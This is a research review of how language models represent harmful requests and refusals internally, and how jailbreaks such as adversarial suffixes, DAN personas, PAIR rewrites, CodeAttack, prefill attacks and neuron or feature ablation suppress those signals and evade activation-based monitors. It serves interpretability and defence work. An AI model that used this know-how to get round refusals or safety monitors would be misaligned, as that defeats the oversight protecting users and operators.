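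The search is also limited because it starts with features close to the refusal direction, so it could easily miss a mechanism like the independent directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found. Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the refusal direction, and say that it may not extend to requests on which the model is especially hard to jailbreak. Their interventions worked least well on requests about child abuse and adult content.

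### What happens to these features under a jailbreak

Yeo and colleagues took harmful requests that an attacker had reworded to look harmless, and had another model restate them plainly. Among the requests that worked as jailbreaks, they kept only those whose plain version was refused by the model being studied. They also examined reworded requests that this model had refused. The table shows how far activation fell from the plain version to the reworded one.

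| | Refusal features | Harm features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, successful jailbreak | 73% | 49% |
| Gemma, failed jailbreak | 18% | 30% |
| Llama, successful jailbreak | 40% | 10% |
| Llama, failed jailbreak | 10% | 5% |

The fall in the refusal features is expected, since Yeo and colleagues chose them for their effect on refusal. The harm features, which are more informative, hardly changed in Llama but lost about half their activation in Gemma. One reason for the loss may be that SAE features often respond to particular words, which rewording removes.

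Suffixes that reframe the request without changing it, for instance as fiction, reduced the refusal features by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, a suffix word sharply reduced the refusal features, and suppressing the harm features as well then had much less effect. The suffix and the harm features therefore seem to act on the same pathway.

A jailbreak may strengthen components that reinforce affirmative replies as well as weaken those that produce refusal. *JailbreakScope* tested seven jailbreak strategies on five models and found both effects. A monitor that reads only refusal features would miss the first effect.

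Yeo and colleagues also tested refusal features as inputs to a probe. They trained probes to separate plainly worded harmful requests from harmless ones, then tested them on plain harmful requests and on reworded ones that had jailbroken the model. A probe that tracked refusal would label the plain requests harmful and the successful jailbreaks harmless, so they counted those labels as correct. A probe on the refusal features was 86% accurate in Gemma and 75% in Llama, compared with 68% and 51% for a probe on the full activation. In Llama, the full-activation probe labelled almost everything harmful, which would be correct if the goal were to detect harmful requests, since all the test requests were harmful. The refusal-feature probe is weak for that purpose because it gives a successful jailbreak the same label as an innocent question.

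### Features that stay dormant until others are ablated

In *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2025) searched for refusal features in the same two models using 861 harmful prompts. They started with the features most similar to the refusal direction and added more until ablating them produced a harmful reply. They then tested the features in small blocks and discarded any block that hardly affected the probability of "I". Ablating the remaining features jailbroke Llama on 70% of the prompts and Gemma on 33%. Ablating the same number of randomly chosen active features jailbroke Llama on no prompts and Gemma on five prompts.

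Across all prompts, 110 features survived in Llama and 2,538 in Gemma. Some were described as relating to harm or violence, but most descriptions were about programming or punctuation. Of these features, 77 in Llama and 1,656 in Gemma were inactive on the prompts for which the search had selected them. When Prakash and colleagues left the inactive features out of the ablation, the number of successful jailbreaks fell from about 600 to 372 in Llama and from about 280 to 103 in Gemma, even though ablating a feature whose weight is already zero should have no effect.

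They concluded that ablating the active features had switched on the dormant ones, which then helped restore the refusal. Interpretability researchers call this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one. To stop the refusal, an intervention had to remove both the active features and their replacements.

The dormant features may not all be backups for refusal. In Llama, 74% of them became active on special tokens, nearly all of these on the marker that opens every text. Yeo and colleagues excluded that marker from their own analysis because its activations are abnormally large and, they found, uninformative. Some of the effect could therefore come from disturbing an unusual token. The Gemma results are some evidence that these features are linked to refusal. When Prakash and colleagues raised the dormant features on the opening marker, Gemma described meditation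 as potentially harmful, and at higher settings refused to discuss it. In Llama, the same intervention produced only broken text that repeated "no".

To find more of the circuit, they trained a factorisation machine, a classifier that takes account of pairs of features as well as single ones. For feature activations $x_1, \ldots, x_d$, it computes

$$\hat{y} = w_0 + \sum_{i} w_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} \langle \mathbf{v}_i, \mathbf{v}_j \rangle\, x_i x_j.$$

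Each feature has a weight $w_i$ and a short learned vector $\mathbf{v}_i$, and the product of two such vectors gives the weight for the pair. Prakash and colleagues added features whose vectors resembled those of the features they already had. In Llama, ablating the new features alone produced a jailbreak on 330 of 372 prompts. The ablation also greatly weakened the original features, which suggests that the new ones feed into them. In Gemma, ablating only the new features produced a jailbreak on just eight prompts. Gemma's refusals may depend on a more diffuse set of features, or the search may have missed the important ones.

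Dormant features are a problem for any monitor that reads a short list of refusal features. Suppose a model refuses whenever features A and B add up to more than 5. On plain harmful requests, A is 6 and B is 0, so a search among active features finds only A. One attack lowers A to 1, but B rises to 5, so the total is 6 and the model still refuses. Another attack lowers A to 1 and keeps B at 0, so the model complies. A monitor that reads only A gives 1 in both cases and cannot distinguish the failed jailbreak from the successful one.

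Real models may have thousands of features like B, and researchers find them only by intervening on other features. The set of features also varies between SAEs. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points share only about 30% of their features. Their own observations of dormant features becoming active came from ablations rather than actual jailbreak prompts, and they leave role-play and many-turn attacks to future work. It is therefore unknown how often this would mislead a monitor in practice.

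### Tracing influence from one feature to the next

Ablation can show that a refusal depends on a feature without showing what activated the feature. An attribution graph traces these connections for a single prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in four steps:

1. They train a cross-layer transcoder, a large set of sparse features that imitates the model's MLP layers. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.
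2. They run the chosen prompt with these features in place of the MLPs. Error nodes supply whatever the features fail to reproduce, and the attention patterns stay as they were in the original model.
3. They compute the influence of every active feature on every later one.
4. They remove the nodes and connections that matter least to the output.

With attention held fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to a target feature $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

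$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t},$$

where $A_{s \to t}$ is the influence of $s$ on $t$ and $h_t$ is the total input to $t$. A feature with activation 4 and a connection of weight 0.5 contributes 2. Because the graph describes a substitute for the model, researchers test it by changing features in the original model and checking whether the predicted effects follow.

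*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. When a user asks directly how to make a bomb, the word "bomb" activates features for weapons. These features and the word "make" together activate features for making a bomb, and then features for dangerous requests. Features for harmful requests and refusals activate next and raise the probability of "I", the usual first word of a refusal.

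Lindsey and colleagues found the same general order when they examined connections across many prompts. Features for particular harms, such as software backdoors, feed features for harmful requests in general, which lead to refusal. Transcoders trained only on ordinary text, without chat dialogues, had very few refusal features. They suggest that a model learns about different kinds of harm in its initial training, and that later training connects this knowledge to refusal. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features repeatedly influenced the refusals. These features fell into several loose groups, which is further evidence against refusal being a single yes-or-no signal.

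Another circuit produces refusals unrelated to harm. When a user asked which sport an unknown person plays, Haiku apologised and said it could not find out. Features that represent being unable to answer seem to be active by default in chats, and features for familiar people or topics suppress them. When the researchers activated the familiarity features, the model named an apparently random sport instead. Joad and colleagues' 11 categories also included refusals of unanswerable requests.

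### Following a jailbreak into the reply

Lindsey and colleagues also traced a partly successful jailbreak in which a word puzzle hid the subject of a dangerous request. Haiku solved the puzzle, began to comply and then refused in its next sentence.

The graph suggests that the model had not recognised the request before it started to answer. Different features each promoted a part of the concealed word, but the parts were combined only in the output. On the tokens just before the reply, two features related to harmful requests or refusals were only about 2% as active as when the user asked directly, and a less specific refusal feature was about 30% as active. A detector of harmful requests that stopped at the end of the prompt might therefore have found very little.

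Writing the word did not trigger a refusal either. The model now represented the dangerous subject but apparently had not connected it with the request for instructions. In a test of this explanation, strengthening a feature for making the weapon at that point activated the harmful-request features and could make the model refuse at once. Without intervention, those features reached about 80% of their usual level only after the model had restated the request in its own words. Even then, the probability of starting a refusal was only about 5%, because the model strongly favoured finishing its sentence, after which it refused.

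The harmful-request features were thus weak when the reply began but strong later, while the model was still complying, so a single jailbreak could produce a low reading before the reply and a high one during it.

A similar prompt with a more obvious disguise failed to jailbreak Haiku. Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, expected it to work like a weaker version of the same attack, but its graph contained no clear features for making a weapon. When they replaced the harmful request with a harmless question about detecting the weapon, Haiku still refused and wrongly implied that the user had asked how to create one, so the disguise had made the model more likely to refuse. They traced the harmful-request features back to find out why, but mostly reached error nodes. They suspect that the prompt resembled jailbreaks from training, but found no feature that confirmed this.

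Feature labels can be misleading. One feature's strongest examples in a public dataset suggested that it was about making bombs. On more varied text, it was just as active for usernames and computer code that contained "bomb". A monitor that relied on the label would flag harmless programmers.

### Can one feature or neuron be enough?

Adding a single feature can make a model refuse more often. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) identified one refusal feature each in Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B. Adding the 4B model's feature raised its refusals of unsafe prompts in XSTest from 69% to 95%, but also raised its refusals of safe prompts from 3% to 52%. As with directions, this is only weak evidence about why the model normally refuses.

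A fall in refusals can be misleading. In a control test by He and colleagues, adding a random feature cut refusals of the unsafe prompts to about 2%. They counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a stock phrase, so a disrupted model could be counted as compliant without giving any useful help. Yeo and colleagues and Prakash and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using a separate classifier to check replies for harmful content.

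Kazemi, Chegini and Safi report in *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* that suppressing one neuron can bypass refusal in seven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They distinguish refusal neurons, which control whether the model expresses harmful knowledge, from concept neurons, which encode that knowledge. The single-neuron result seems to conflict with the evidence for backup features, but both could be right if many features feed into the same neuron.

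A neuron is an attractive detector because it is part of the model and can be read without an SAE. A concept neuron might indicate a harmful subject and a refusal neuron an approaching refusal, much like the two groups of features Yeo and colleagues describe. But a neuron that controls refusal when researchers set its value does not necessarily predict refusal in normal operation. SAE features are not necessarily better detectors than the full activations. In a 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability researchers compared the two as inputs to classifiers for text about biological weapons. Features helped in a few situations, but the full activations were a strong baseline and might be preferable where accuracy matters most.

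### How much of the circuit is known?

Interventions in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Claude 3.5 Haiku support the broad order in which harm features precede refusal features. All three models date from 2024, and none was among the largest even then. The work is now easier to extend because Anthropic released tools in 2025 for producing attribution graphs of models with public weights.

Even in these models, much of the behaviour remains unexplained. Prakash and colleagues' ablations left about two thirds of Gemma's refusals in place. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases come from that quarter. Ameisen and colleagues report that pruning typically removes 90% of a graph's nodes and about 20% of the behaviour the graph explained.

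The substitutes for the model's activations are also imperfect. In an 18-layer test model, the largest transcoder matched the model's most likely next token on only half of the test prompts. Error nodes make the output match exactly on any one prompt, but they mark the missing computation without explaining it. The graphs leave out how the model decides which earlier tokens to attend to, which mattered in the word-puzzle jailbreak. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for starting a new sentence, Haiku mostly refused if they held attention fixed, but kept complying if they let attention change.

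SAEs can lose part of the refusal signal. Yeo and colleagues used SAEs trained on models without chat training, and in Gemma the reconstructed refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.86 with the original. Further training on chat data raised this to 0.98. A monitor that reads only SAE features cannot detect what the reconstruction leaves out, but a probe on the full activation can.

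## Does a jailbroken model still register that the request is harmful?

A jailbroken model often still registers that a request is harmful. A jailbreak can stop a refusal while leaving a clear sign of the harm in the model's activations. Some jailbreaks weaken that sign too, at least until the model has begun its reply. The usual refusal direction doesn't distinguish these two cases, so researchers have looked for separate measures of harmfulness and refusal.

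### A suffix that draws attention away from the request

Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix that jailbreaks Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful instructions that the model refuses and ran each one unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The random suffix controlled for the effect of appending any text. For each run, they computed the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

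The similarity was very high for the unchanged instructions and stayed high with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level measured for 128 harmless instructions.

To find out why, they used direct feature attribution to identify the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly to the refusal direction. The adversarial suffix greatly reduced these heads' contribution to that direction. The heads normally attend from the last token to the instruction, which contains the harmful content. With the suffix added, they attended to the suffix instead, so they presumably carried less of the harmful content forward.

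This experiment covers one model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues do not claim a full explanation. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) reports the same shift of attention in a broader study of suffixes produced by GCG, a search method. The shift was stronger for suffixes that worked on more requests. Suppressing it made the attacks less effective with little harm to the model's usefulness, which is evidence that the shift helps cause the jailbreak.

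Harmful content may still leave a trace in the activations when the reading on the refusal direction is low. The adversarial suffix comes after the instruction, so it does not change the activations on the instruction's own tokens. Arditi and colleagues also mention a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues in which adversarial suffixes barely altered a model's representation of harmfulness. That finding is compatible with a low refusal reading if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

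### Harmfulness at one token, refusal at another

Zhao and colleagues looked for the two signals at different places in the prompt. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the template text that follows it. Both tokens come late enough to reflect the whole request, so any difference between their activations must come from the template tokens and what the model computes there.

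They sorted plainly worded requests into the four groups described earlier: harmful or harmless, and refused or accepted. At each position, they used the refused harmful requests and the accepted harmless ones as two reference clusters. They then checked which cluster the other two groups resembled. One way they measured this was

$$s(\mathbf{x}) = \cos(\mathbf{x}, C_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(\mathbf{x}, C_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

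where $\mathbf{x}$ is the activation and each cosine measures its similarity to a cluster. A positive score means that the activation is more like those of refused harmful requests.

At the end of the instruction, the activations clustered by harmfulness. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to other harmful requests, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to other harmless ones. At the last post-instruction token, the activations clustered by whether the model would refuse, so both groups were closer to the opposite cluster. For example, a harmless question about killing a frozen program that the model refused would tend to be near harmless requests at the first position and near refused requests at the second.

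Zhao and colleagues repeated the measurement at neighbouring positions, including every post-instruction token in Llama 2. Only the last token of the instruction separated harmful from harmless requests correctly in all the models (versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2). A detector that reads one or two tokens too late may therefore measure something other than harmfulness.

They also acknowledge that the last post-instruction token might still represent harmfulness, with the model misjudging the requests it wrongly accepts or refuses. The activations at that token would then match the model's behaviour without representing refusal. Clustering cannot rule this out, so they turned to interventions.

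### The reply inversion task

The harmfulness direction is the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters of activations at the end of the instruction. In Llama 2, its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1. But adding either direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, so this standard steering test does not show that they represent different things.

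Zhao and colleagues separated them by appending a question to the request. The question asks whether the prompt could cause harm, and tells the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual association, since a harmful request now calls for an affirmative word and a harmless one for a negative word. They illustrate the results with two requests:

| Request | No intervention | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
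|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | "No" | "Certainly", when added | "No" |
| Make a bomb | "Certainly" | "No", when reversed | "No" |

Adding the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about the cake from "No" to "Certainly", as if the cake were dangerous. If this direction merely triggered refusal words, the answer would have stayed "No". Adding the refusal direction to the bomb request changes a correct "Certainly" to "No", which is the opposite of what a harmfulness signal should do.

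A reader of Zhao and colleagues' LessWrong post about the work objected to the term "refusal". The refusal rate reported for this task is the share of "No" answers, but answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The reader argued that the refusal direction had failed to cause a real refusal, which might undermine the claim that it controls refusal. An author confirmed in reply that the rate counted "No" answers and said that the direction is named for what it usually does. In the author's view, the direction triggers words that convey refusal, and the context determines which words appear. The author left open whether models have a deeper representation of declining to answer.

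If the refusal direction pushes the model towards "No" whatever the question, this could hide a change in the model's assessment of harm. The cake result therefore doesn't prove that the refusal direction has no effect on this assessment. The evidence about the harmfulness direction is stronger, because its effect is the opposite of what the usual link between harm and negative words would lead us to expect.

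Zhao and colleagues also found that the harmfulness direction varies more between categories of risk than the refusal direction does. A monitor that uses a single harmfulness direction may therefore be less sensitive to some kinds of harm than to others.

### Compliance with the harm signal intact

Zhao and colleagues found that jailbreak prompts had a negative refusal score overall, so on this measure the prompts resembled requests that the model accepts. The harmfulness score was still large for some kinds of jailbreak. Zhao and colleagues describe these scores as the model's "beliefs", but a score only measures which group of earlier prompts an activation resembles.

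*Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites a finding by Zou and colleagues that the model still represented the request as harmful in 90% of successful jailbreaks. This share depends heavily on which attacks the researchers include. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery, 2024) found that successful jailbreaks significantly lowered the harmfulness signal in most of the models it studied.

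Kwon found that prefill attacks, in which the attacker supplies the opening of the model's reply, separate refusal from the harm signal especially cleanly. In Qwen 2.5 7B, such an attack cut the refusal rate on harmful prompts from 98% to 24%, while a probe for harmfulness kept an AUC of 1.00. Prefill attacks are a favourable case for the harm signal, though, because they leave the request unchanged, and activations on the request's tokens can't reflect text that comes later.

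Fine-tuning can also make a model comply with harmful requests. This is not a jailbreak in the sense used here, because it changes the model's weights rather than the prompt, but it also tests whether the two signals separate. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this barely changed the harmfulness signal. They therefore suggest that Latent Guard, their detector based on this signal, would keep working after such an attack.

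According to their project page, the refusal signal also changed little. This is puzzling if the signal tracks what the model is about to do, since the retrained models no longer refused. *RefusalGuard* (2026), by contrast, reports that as harmful fine-tuning went on, activations lined up less and less with the original cone of refusal directions, and the cone itself moved. A monitor that kept using the original directions would gradually lose its signal. The studies may differ in how they measure refusal or retrain the model, but neither result contradicts the finding that the harmfulness signal survives.

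### What stops the harm signal from causing a refusal

One possible explanation is that other features suppress the ones that would normally lead to refusal. On any given prompt, about 99% of a model's SAE or transcoder features are inactive. Swain and Dutta (2026) point out in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* that a feature can be inactive either because nothing in the prompt activates it or because other features suppress it.

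Suppose the content of a harmful request contributes 6 to the input of a safety feature, and the model refuses. An attacker then rewrites the request as fiction, which activates storytelling features that contribute −6. The total is now 0, the same as for a cake recipe request that contributes nothing. A monitor that reads only the feature's activation cannot distinguish the two prompts.

To find such features, Swain and Dutta define a score called Counterfactual Activation Potential:

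$$\mathrm{CAP}(f) = z_{\alpha}(f)\, z_{\gamma}(f)\, \mathrm{SC}(f).$$

The first factor comes from $\alpha_f$, which measures how closely the residual stream matches the pattern that activates feature $f$. The second comes from the total suppression

$$\gamma_f = \sum_s |w_{s \to f}|\, \bar{a}_s,$$

where the sum covers active features $s$ with negative connections to $f$, $w_{s \to f}$ is the connection's weight and $\bar{a}_s$ is the average activation of $s$. Swain and Dutta average $\alpha_f$ and $\gamma_f$ over refused harmful prompts and convert each to a $z$-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average feature. The last factor, safety criticality, is the share of refusals that turn into compliance when the researchers set the feature to zero.

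The score is meant to be high only when all three factors are high, but the formula does not quite ensure this. A feature that is below average on both alignment and suppression has two negative $z$-scores, and their product is positive. Alignment also isn't independent of suppression, because the residual stream already contains what the suppressing features have written to it.

Swain and Dutta's ablation experiments give more direct evidence. They chose 50 candidate features in each of five models by comparing activations on refused and benign prompts, then ablated them one at a time. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into compliance when ablated. One changed refusal is a weak test, but ablating the most influential feature, in Gemma 3 4B, turned refusal into compliance on 82.5% of the prompts tested. Some of these refusals may already have been fragile.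 The prompts came from WildJailbreak, a collection of adversarial and ordinary requests, and Qwen3 8B, for example, refused only 36.8% of them.

PAIR is an attack in which another language model keeps rewording a refused request until the target complies. In Qwen3 8B, one safety feature's activation fell from 44.1 on the refused version of a request to 19.9 on the successful one, while the suppression acting on it rose 3.3-fold. In Qwen3 1.7B, the highest-scoring feature's activation fell by 80%. Both features remained partly active under the jailbreak.

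Some important features became more active under the jailbreak, including four of the ten examined in Qwen3 8B and the Gemma feature with 82.5% criticality, which rose by 16%. A feature can thus be necessary for many refusals even if an attack does not suppress it, so a monitor built from the most critical features could miss the change.

To test whether suppression can cause compliance, Swain and Dutta left the prompt unchanged and multiplied the activations of the suppressing features by eight. The safety features' activation fell by 42% on average, and the model complied with 29% of the requests it had refused. Doing the same to random active features from the same layers led it to comply with only 5%. Returning one suppressed feature to its earlier level on a jailbreak prompt seldom restored the refusal. They take this as a sign that refusal depends on several features together.

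Kumar and Ahuja reached a similar conclusion by looking for the smallest change to the activations that makes a jailbroken model refuse again. They matched the tokens of a successful jailbreak to those of the plain, refused request. They then replaced parts of the jailbreak's activations with the corresponding parts from the plain request, changing one SAE direction at one token each time. In Llama 3.1 8B, it took six changes on average to restore the refusal.

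The changes that mattered most were on the tokens of the user's request in earlier layers, and almost all on punctuation and post-instruction tokens in later layers. This agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that the model represents harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template, and suggests that a jailbreak can interfere with either stage.

### Attacks that hide the harm as well

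*HARC* measures both signals at Zhao and colleagues' two token positions. It computes the directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, and compares three kinds of successful jailbreaks. DAN prompts give the model a persona, PAIR rewrites the request, and CodeAttack hides it in a programming task. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B in a late layer.

| Prompt | Harmfulness, end of prompt | Refusal, end of prompt | Both signals, during the reply |
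|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless request | Low | Low | Low |
| Plain harmful request | High | High | High |
| DAN | High | Low | High |
| PAIR | Below harmless requests | High | High |
| CodeAttack | Low | Low | Moderate |

Only CodeAttack suppresses both the harmfulness and refusal signals before the reply. DAN suppresses refusal but leaves harmfulness intact, as in the jailbreaks that Zhao and colleagues describe. PAIR suppresses only the harmfulness signal. *HARC* suggests that PAIR's rewritten requests resemble educational or safety-minded text, which would explain why they register as even less harmful than ordinary harmless requests.

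The PAIR result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a low refusal signal causes the jailbreak, because the model complied even though the signal was high. The results for Qwen 2.5 7B fit this idea even less well, since DAN and PAIR prompts both jailbroke the model despite moderate to high readings on both directions. Measuring these directions on the prompt evidently misses something that affects the model's decision.

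For the reply, *HARC* computes a new harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with benign ones, and a new refusal direction by comparing refusals with harmful replies. Both use activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the reply. On these directions, DAN and PAIR replies looked like other harmful replies. *HARC* concludes that the model registers the harm as it writes, but too late to change course. In the word-puzzle jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the harmful-request features likewise became strong only after the reply had begun.

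The readings during the reply probably make the signal look easier to use than it is, because *HARC* plots each kind of attack at the token where its signal peaks, and a monitor would not have that position in advance. A high "refusal" reading is also hard to interpret while a model is complying. In Qwen, the two reply directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69, so the refusal reading may largely reflect harmful content.

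### Training the signals to move together

HARC is also the name of a training method based on these measurements. If harmfulness and refusal always rose together on harmful requests, an attack that suppressed only one of them would be less likely to work. On harmful prompts, the method adds the penalty

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the activations' cosine similarities with the two directions and $m$ is a target level. With a target of 0.5 and readings of 0.6 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal, the penalty is $0 + 0.4$, so training raises the refusal reading. On harmless prompts, the method penalises any positive reading. It applies the same rule to the directions for the reply. Two further terms train the model to refuse harmful requests in words and keep its answers to harmless ones close to the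 original model's.

The average success rate across four kinds of attack fell from 43.0% to 9.2% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 63.2% to 13.3% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Llama's refusals of harmless prompts on XSTest also fell, from 10.9% to 3.5%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data reduced the attack success rate on Llama to 15.7% but raised its refusals of harmless prompts to 23.9%. Coupling may not explain the whole difference, since ordinary fine-tuning also lacked the term that protects harmless answers.

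Zhang, Wang and colleagues similarly find in *LLM-VA* that a model's judgement of whether a request is safe and its decision to answer lie along almost perpendicular directions. They change the model's weights to align the two directions.

This approach is less effective against CodeAttack, whose success rate fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Even after training, the activations for its prompts stayed close to those for harmless prompts. *HARC* attributes this to the lack of an initial signal for the training to strengthen. The success rate fell further in Llama 3.1 70B, from 68.8% to 24.2%.

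### Reading both signals

A monitor that measures only refusal would misclassify the suffix attack on Qwen 1.8B and the DAN attack on Llama as harmless prompts. Measuring only harmfulness would catch the DAN prompts, but it would also flag every plain harmful request that the model would refuse anyway.

A detector can combine the two signals by flagging prompts with high harmfulness at the end of the instruction and low refusal at the end of the template. It would flag a DAN prompt that is about to succeed, but not a harmful request that the model is about to decline or a harmless one that it is about to refuse by mistake. It would also flag harmful requests that the model accepts without any jailbreak, because these have the same pattern in Zhao and colleagues' data. The pattern alone therefore doesn't prove a jailbreak, though an operator may want to stop both kinds of request.

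Even on Llama, the rule would miss the other two attacks in the table. A PAIR prompt has low harmfulness and high refusal, the pattern of a harmless request that the model is about to refuse by mistake. A CodeAttack prompt looks harmless on both measures. The choice of layer also matters because, in Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are closely aligned around layer 12 and separate in the late layers. A monitor placed too early would measure nearly the same thing twice.

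Reading the activations again during the reply could detect PAIR attacks and perhaps CodeAttack. The operator would have to hold back the first few dozen tokens or accept that the user may see some harmful text before the monitor reacts. A threshold low enough to detect CodeAttack's moderate signal might also flag more harmless replies.

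## Do different jailbreaks leave the same internal trace?

If all jailbreaks changed a model's activations in the same way, a detector trained on known attacks could recognise new ones. *HARC* compared three attacks and found that each produced a different pattern. Two larger studies disagree with each other about how much jailbreaks have in common. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used a vector from one kind of jailbreak to stop many others. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues found that probes trained on some attacks often failed on the rest.

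### A vector from one attack that stops others

A jailbreak vector measures how an attack shifts a model's activations. Ball and colleagues ran each harmful request with and without the attack, and recorded the residual stream in a middle layer at the last token of the instruction. The vector is the average difference between the two sets of activations over 282 requests.

The researchers tested 26 types of attack on four easily jailbroken models: two versions of Vicuna, Qwen 1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each model, they kept the 12 to 14 types that worked well. The vectors for different attacks had average cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, depending on the model. Two control vectors were much less similar to them. One came from translating requests into Italian, which did not jailbreak the models, and the other represented happiness.

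Ball and colleagues tested the vectors on 20 successful jailbreak prompts of each type, subtracting one vector at a time from the activations at every token. Subtracting a jailbreak vector lowered the success rate from 100% to an average of at most 14% across attack types, while subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The vector for GCG, which appends meaningless suffixes, reduced the success rate to zero in all three models they tested it on, even though most of the other attacks use readable language.

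The effects were similar in three Llama models that are harder to jailbreak, but these tests used only two or three attacks and at most 50 prompts per model. Adding the vectors instead of subtracting them made models comply more often, and the effect was again much larger than with a random vector.

Subtracting the vectors also lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by up to 2.8 percentage points in Vicuna and MPT, by up to 5 in the Llama models and by 16 in Qwen. The vectors also stopped jailbreaks most reliably in Qwen, so general damage to the model may explain some of that success. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the random vector left 61% of Qwen's jailbreaks working.

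### Is a weaker harmfulness signal the common factor?

Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making requests look less harmful to the model. They computed a harmfulness direction from harmful questions and harmless rewrites that kept most of the wording. Jailbreaks made the activations at the end of the instruction less similar to this direction, most strongly in Vicuna 13B and much less in MPT 7B.

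The size of the drop did not predict how well an attack worked. The "distractors" and "poems" attacks tended to cause the largest drops, but "poems" succeeded on only 33% of requests in Vicuna 13B. In Qwen, the "evil confidant" persona caused a smaller drop but succeeded on 96% of requests.

Researchers also removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector before subtracting the vector. In six of the seven models, 30% to 58% of jailbreaks still worked, compared with 0% to 14% with the full vectors. The harmfulness direction therefore accounts for much of the vectors' power to stop jailbreaks in those models. In the seventh, MPT, the success rate rose only from 4.5% to 6.6%.

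Removing the direction barely reduced the vectors' similarity to one another, so they must share something else. It could be another part of the jailbreak mechanism, or it could simply reflect that most jailbreak prompts are longer than the plain request and contain extra instructions. The Italian control doesn't rule out the second explanation, because a translation adds no instructions.

The harmfulness direction may also partly measure refusal. Ball and colleagues validated it by showing that adding it to harmless questions produced refusals, but Zhao and colleagues found that adding either a harmfulness direction or a refusal direction has this effect. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions align most closely in the middle of the model, roughly where Ball and colleagues measured. Ball and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with the finding that some jailbreaks weaken refusal without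 removing the harm signal.

### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

Kirch and colleagues applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests and added the unmodified requests, for 10,800 prompts in total. They ran these on five models and used HarmBench's automated grader to label each reply as a success or failure. Successes made up 5% to 12% of attempts in four of the models and 36% in Ministral 8B, which the researchers describe as lacking safety fine-tuning.

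For each model, they trained probes on equal numbers of successful and failed jailbreak attempts, using activations from the last token of the prompt. They compared linear probes with two non-linear probes, a small MLP and a small transformer. When the test prompts came from the same attacks as the training prompts, the non-linear probes were no more accurate overall than the linear ones.

They then trained on nine of the ten most successful attacks and tested on the tenth, leaving out each attack in turn. The table shows average accuracy.

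| Model | Linear probe, known attacks | Linear probe, held-out attack | MLP probe, held-out attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 77% | 47% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87% | 62% | 55% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 83% | 64% | 55% |
| Ministral 8B | 89% | 79% | 74% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 41% | 51% |

Kirch and colleagues conclude that different attacks exploit different features of the prompt and transfer is specific to families of attack. Probe accuracy varied widely around the average. In Ministral and both Llama models, linear probes were over 80% accurate on more than a third of the held-out attacks.

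Comparing these figures with the 50% expected from random guessing overstates how good the probes are, because the held-out sets contained every prompt for an attack, and most of those prompts failed in most models. In Llama 3.2 3B, no attack succeeded on more than about 14% of requests, so always predicting failure would have been right at least about 86% of the time, while the linear probe was right 64% of the time.

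A probe with low accuracy may still have useful signal. Suppose an unfamiliar attack raises the probe's score above its threshold for every prompt. The probe would label them all successes, and its accuracy would fall sharply even if the real successes still scored highest. A higher threshold could fix this, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new attack to set it.

The results for Ministral may also be better because its probes had many more successful attacks to learn from. Attacks succeeded on it over six times as often as on Gemma.

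### Using the probes to change behaviour

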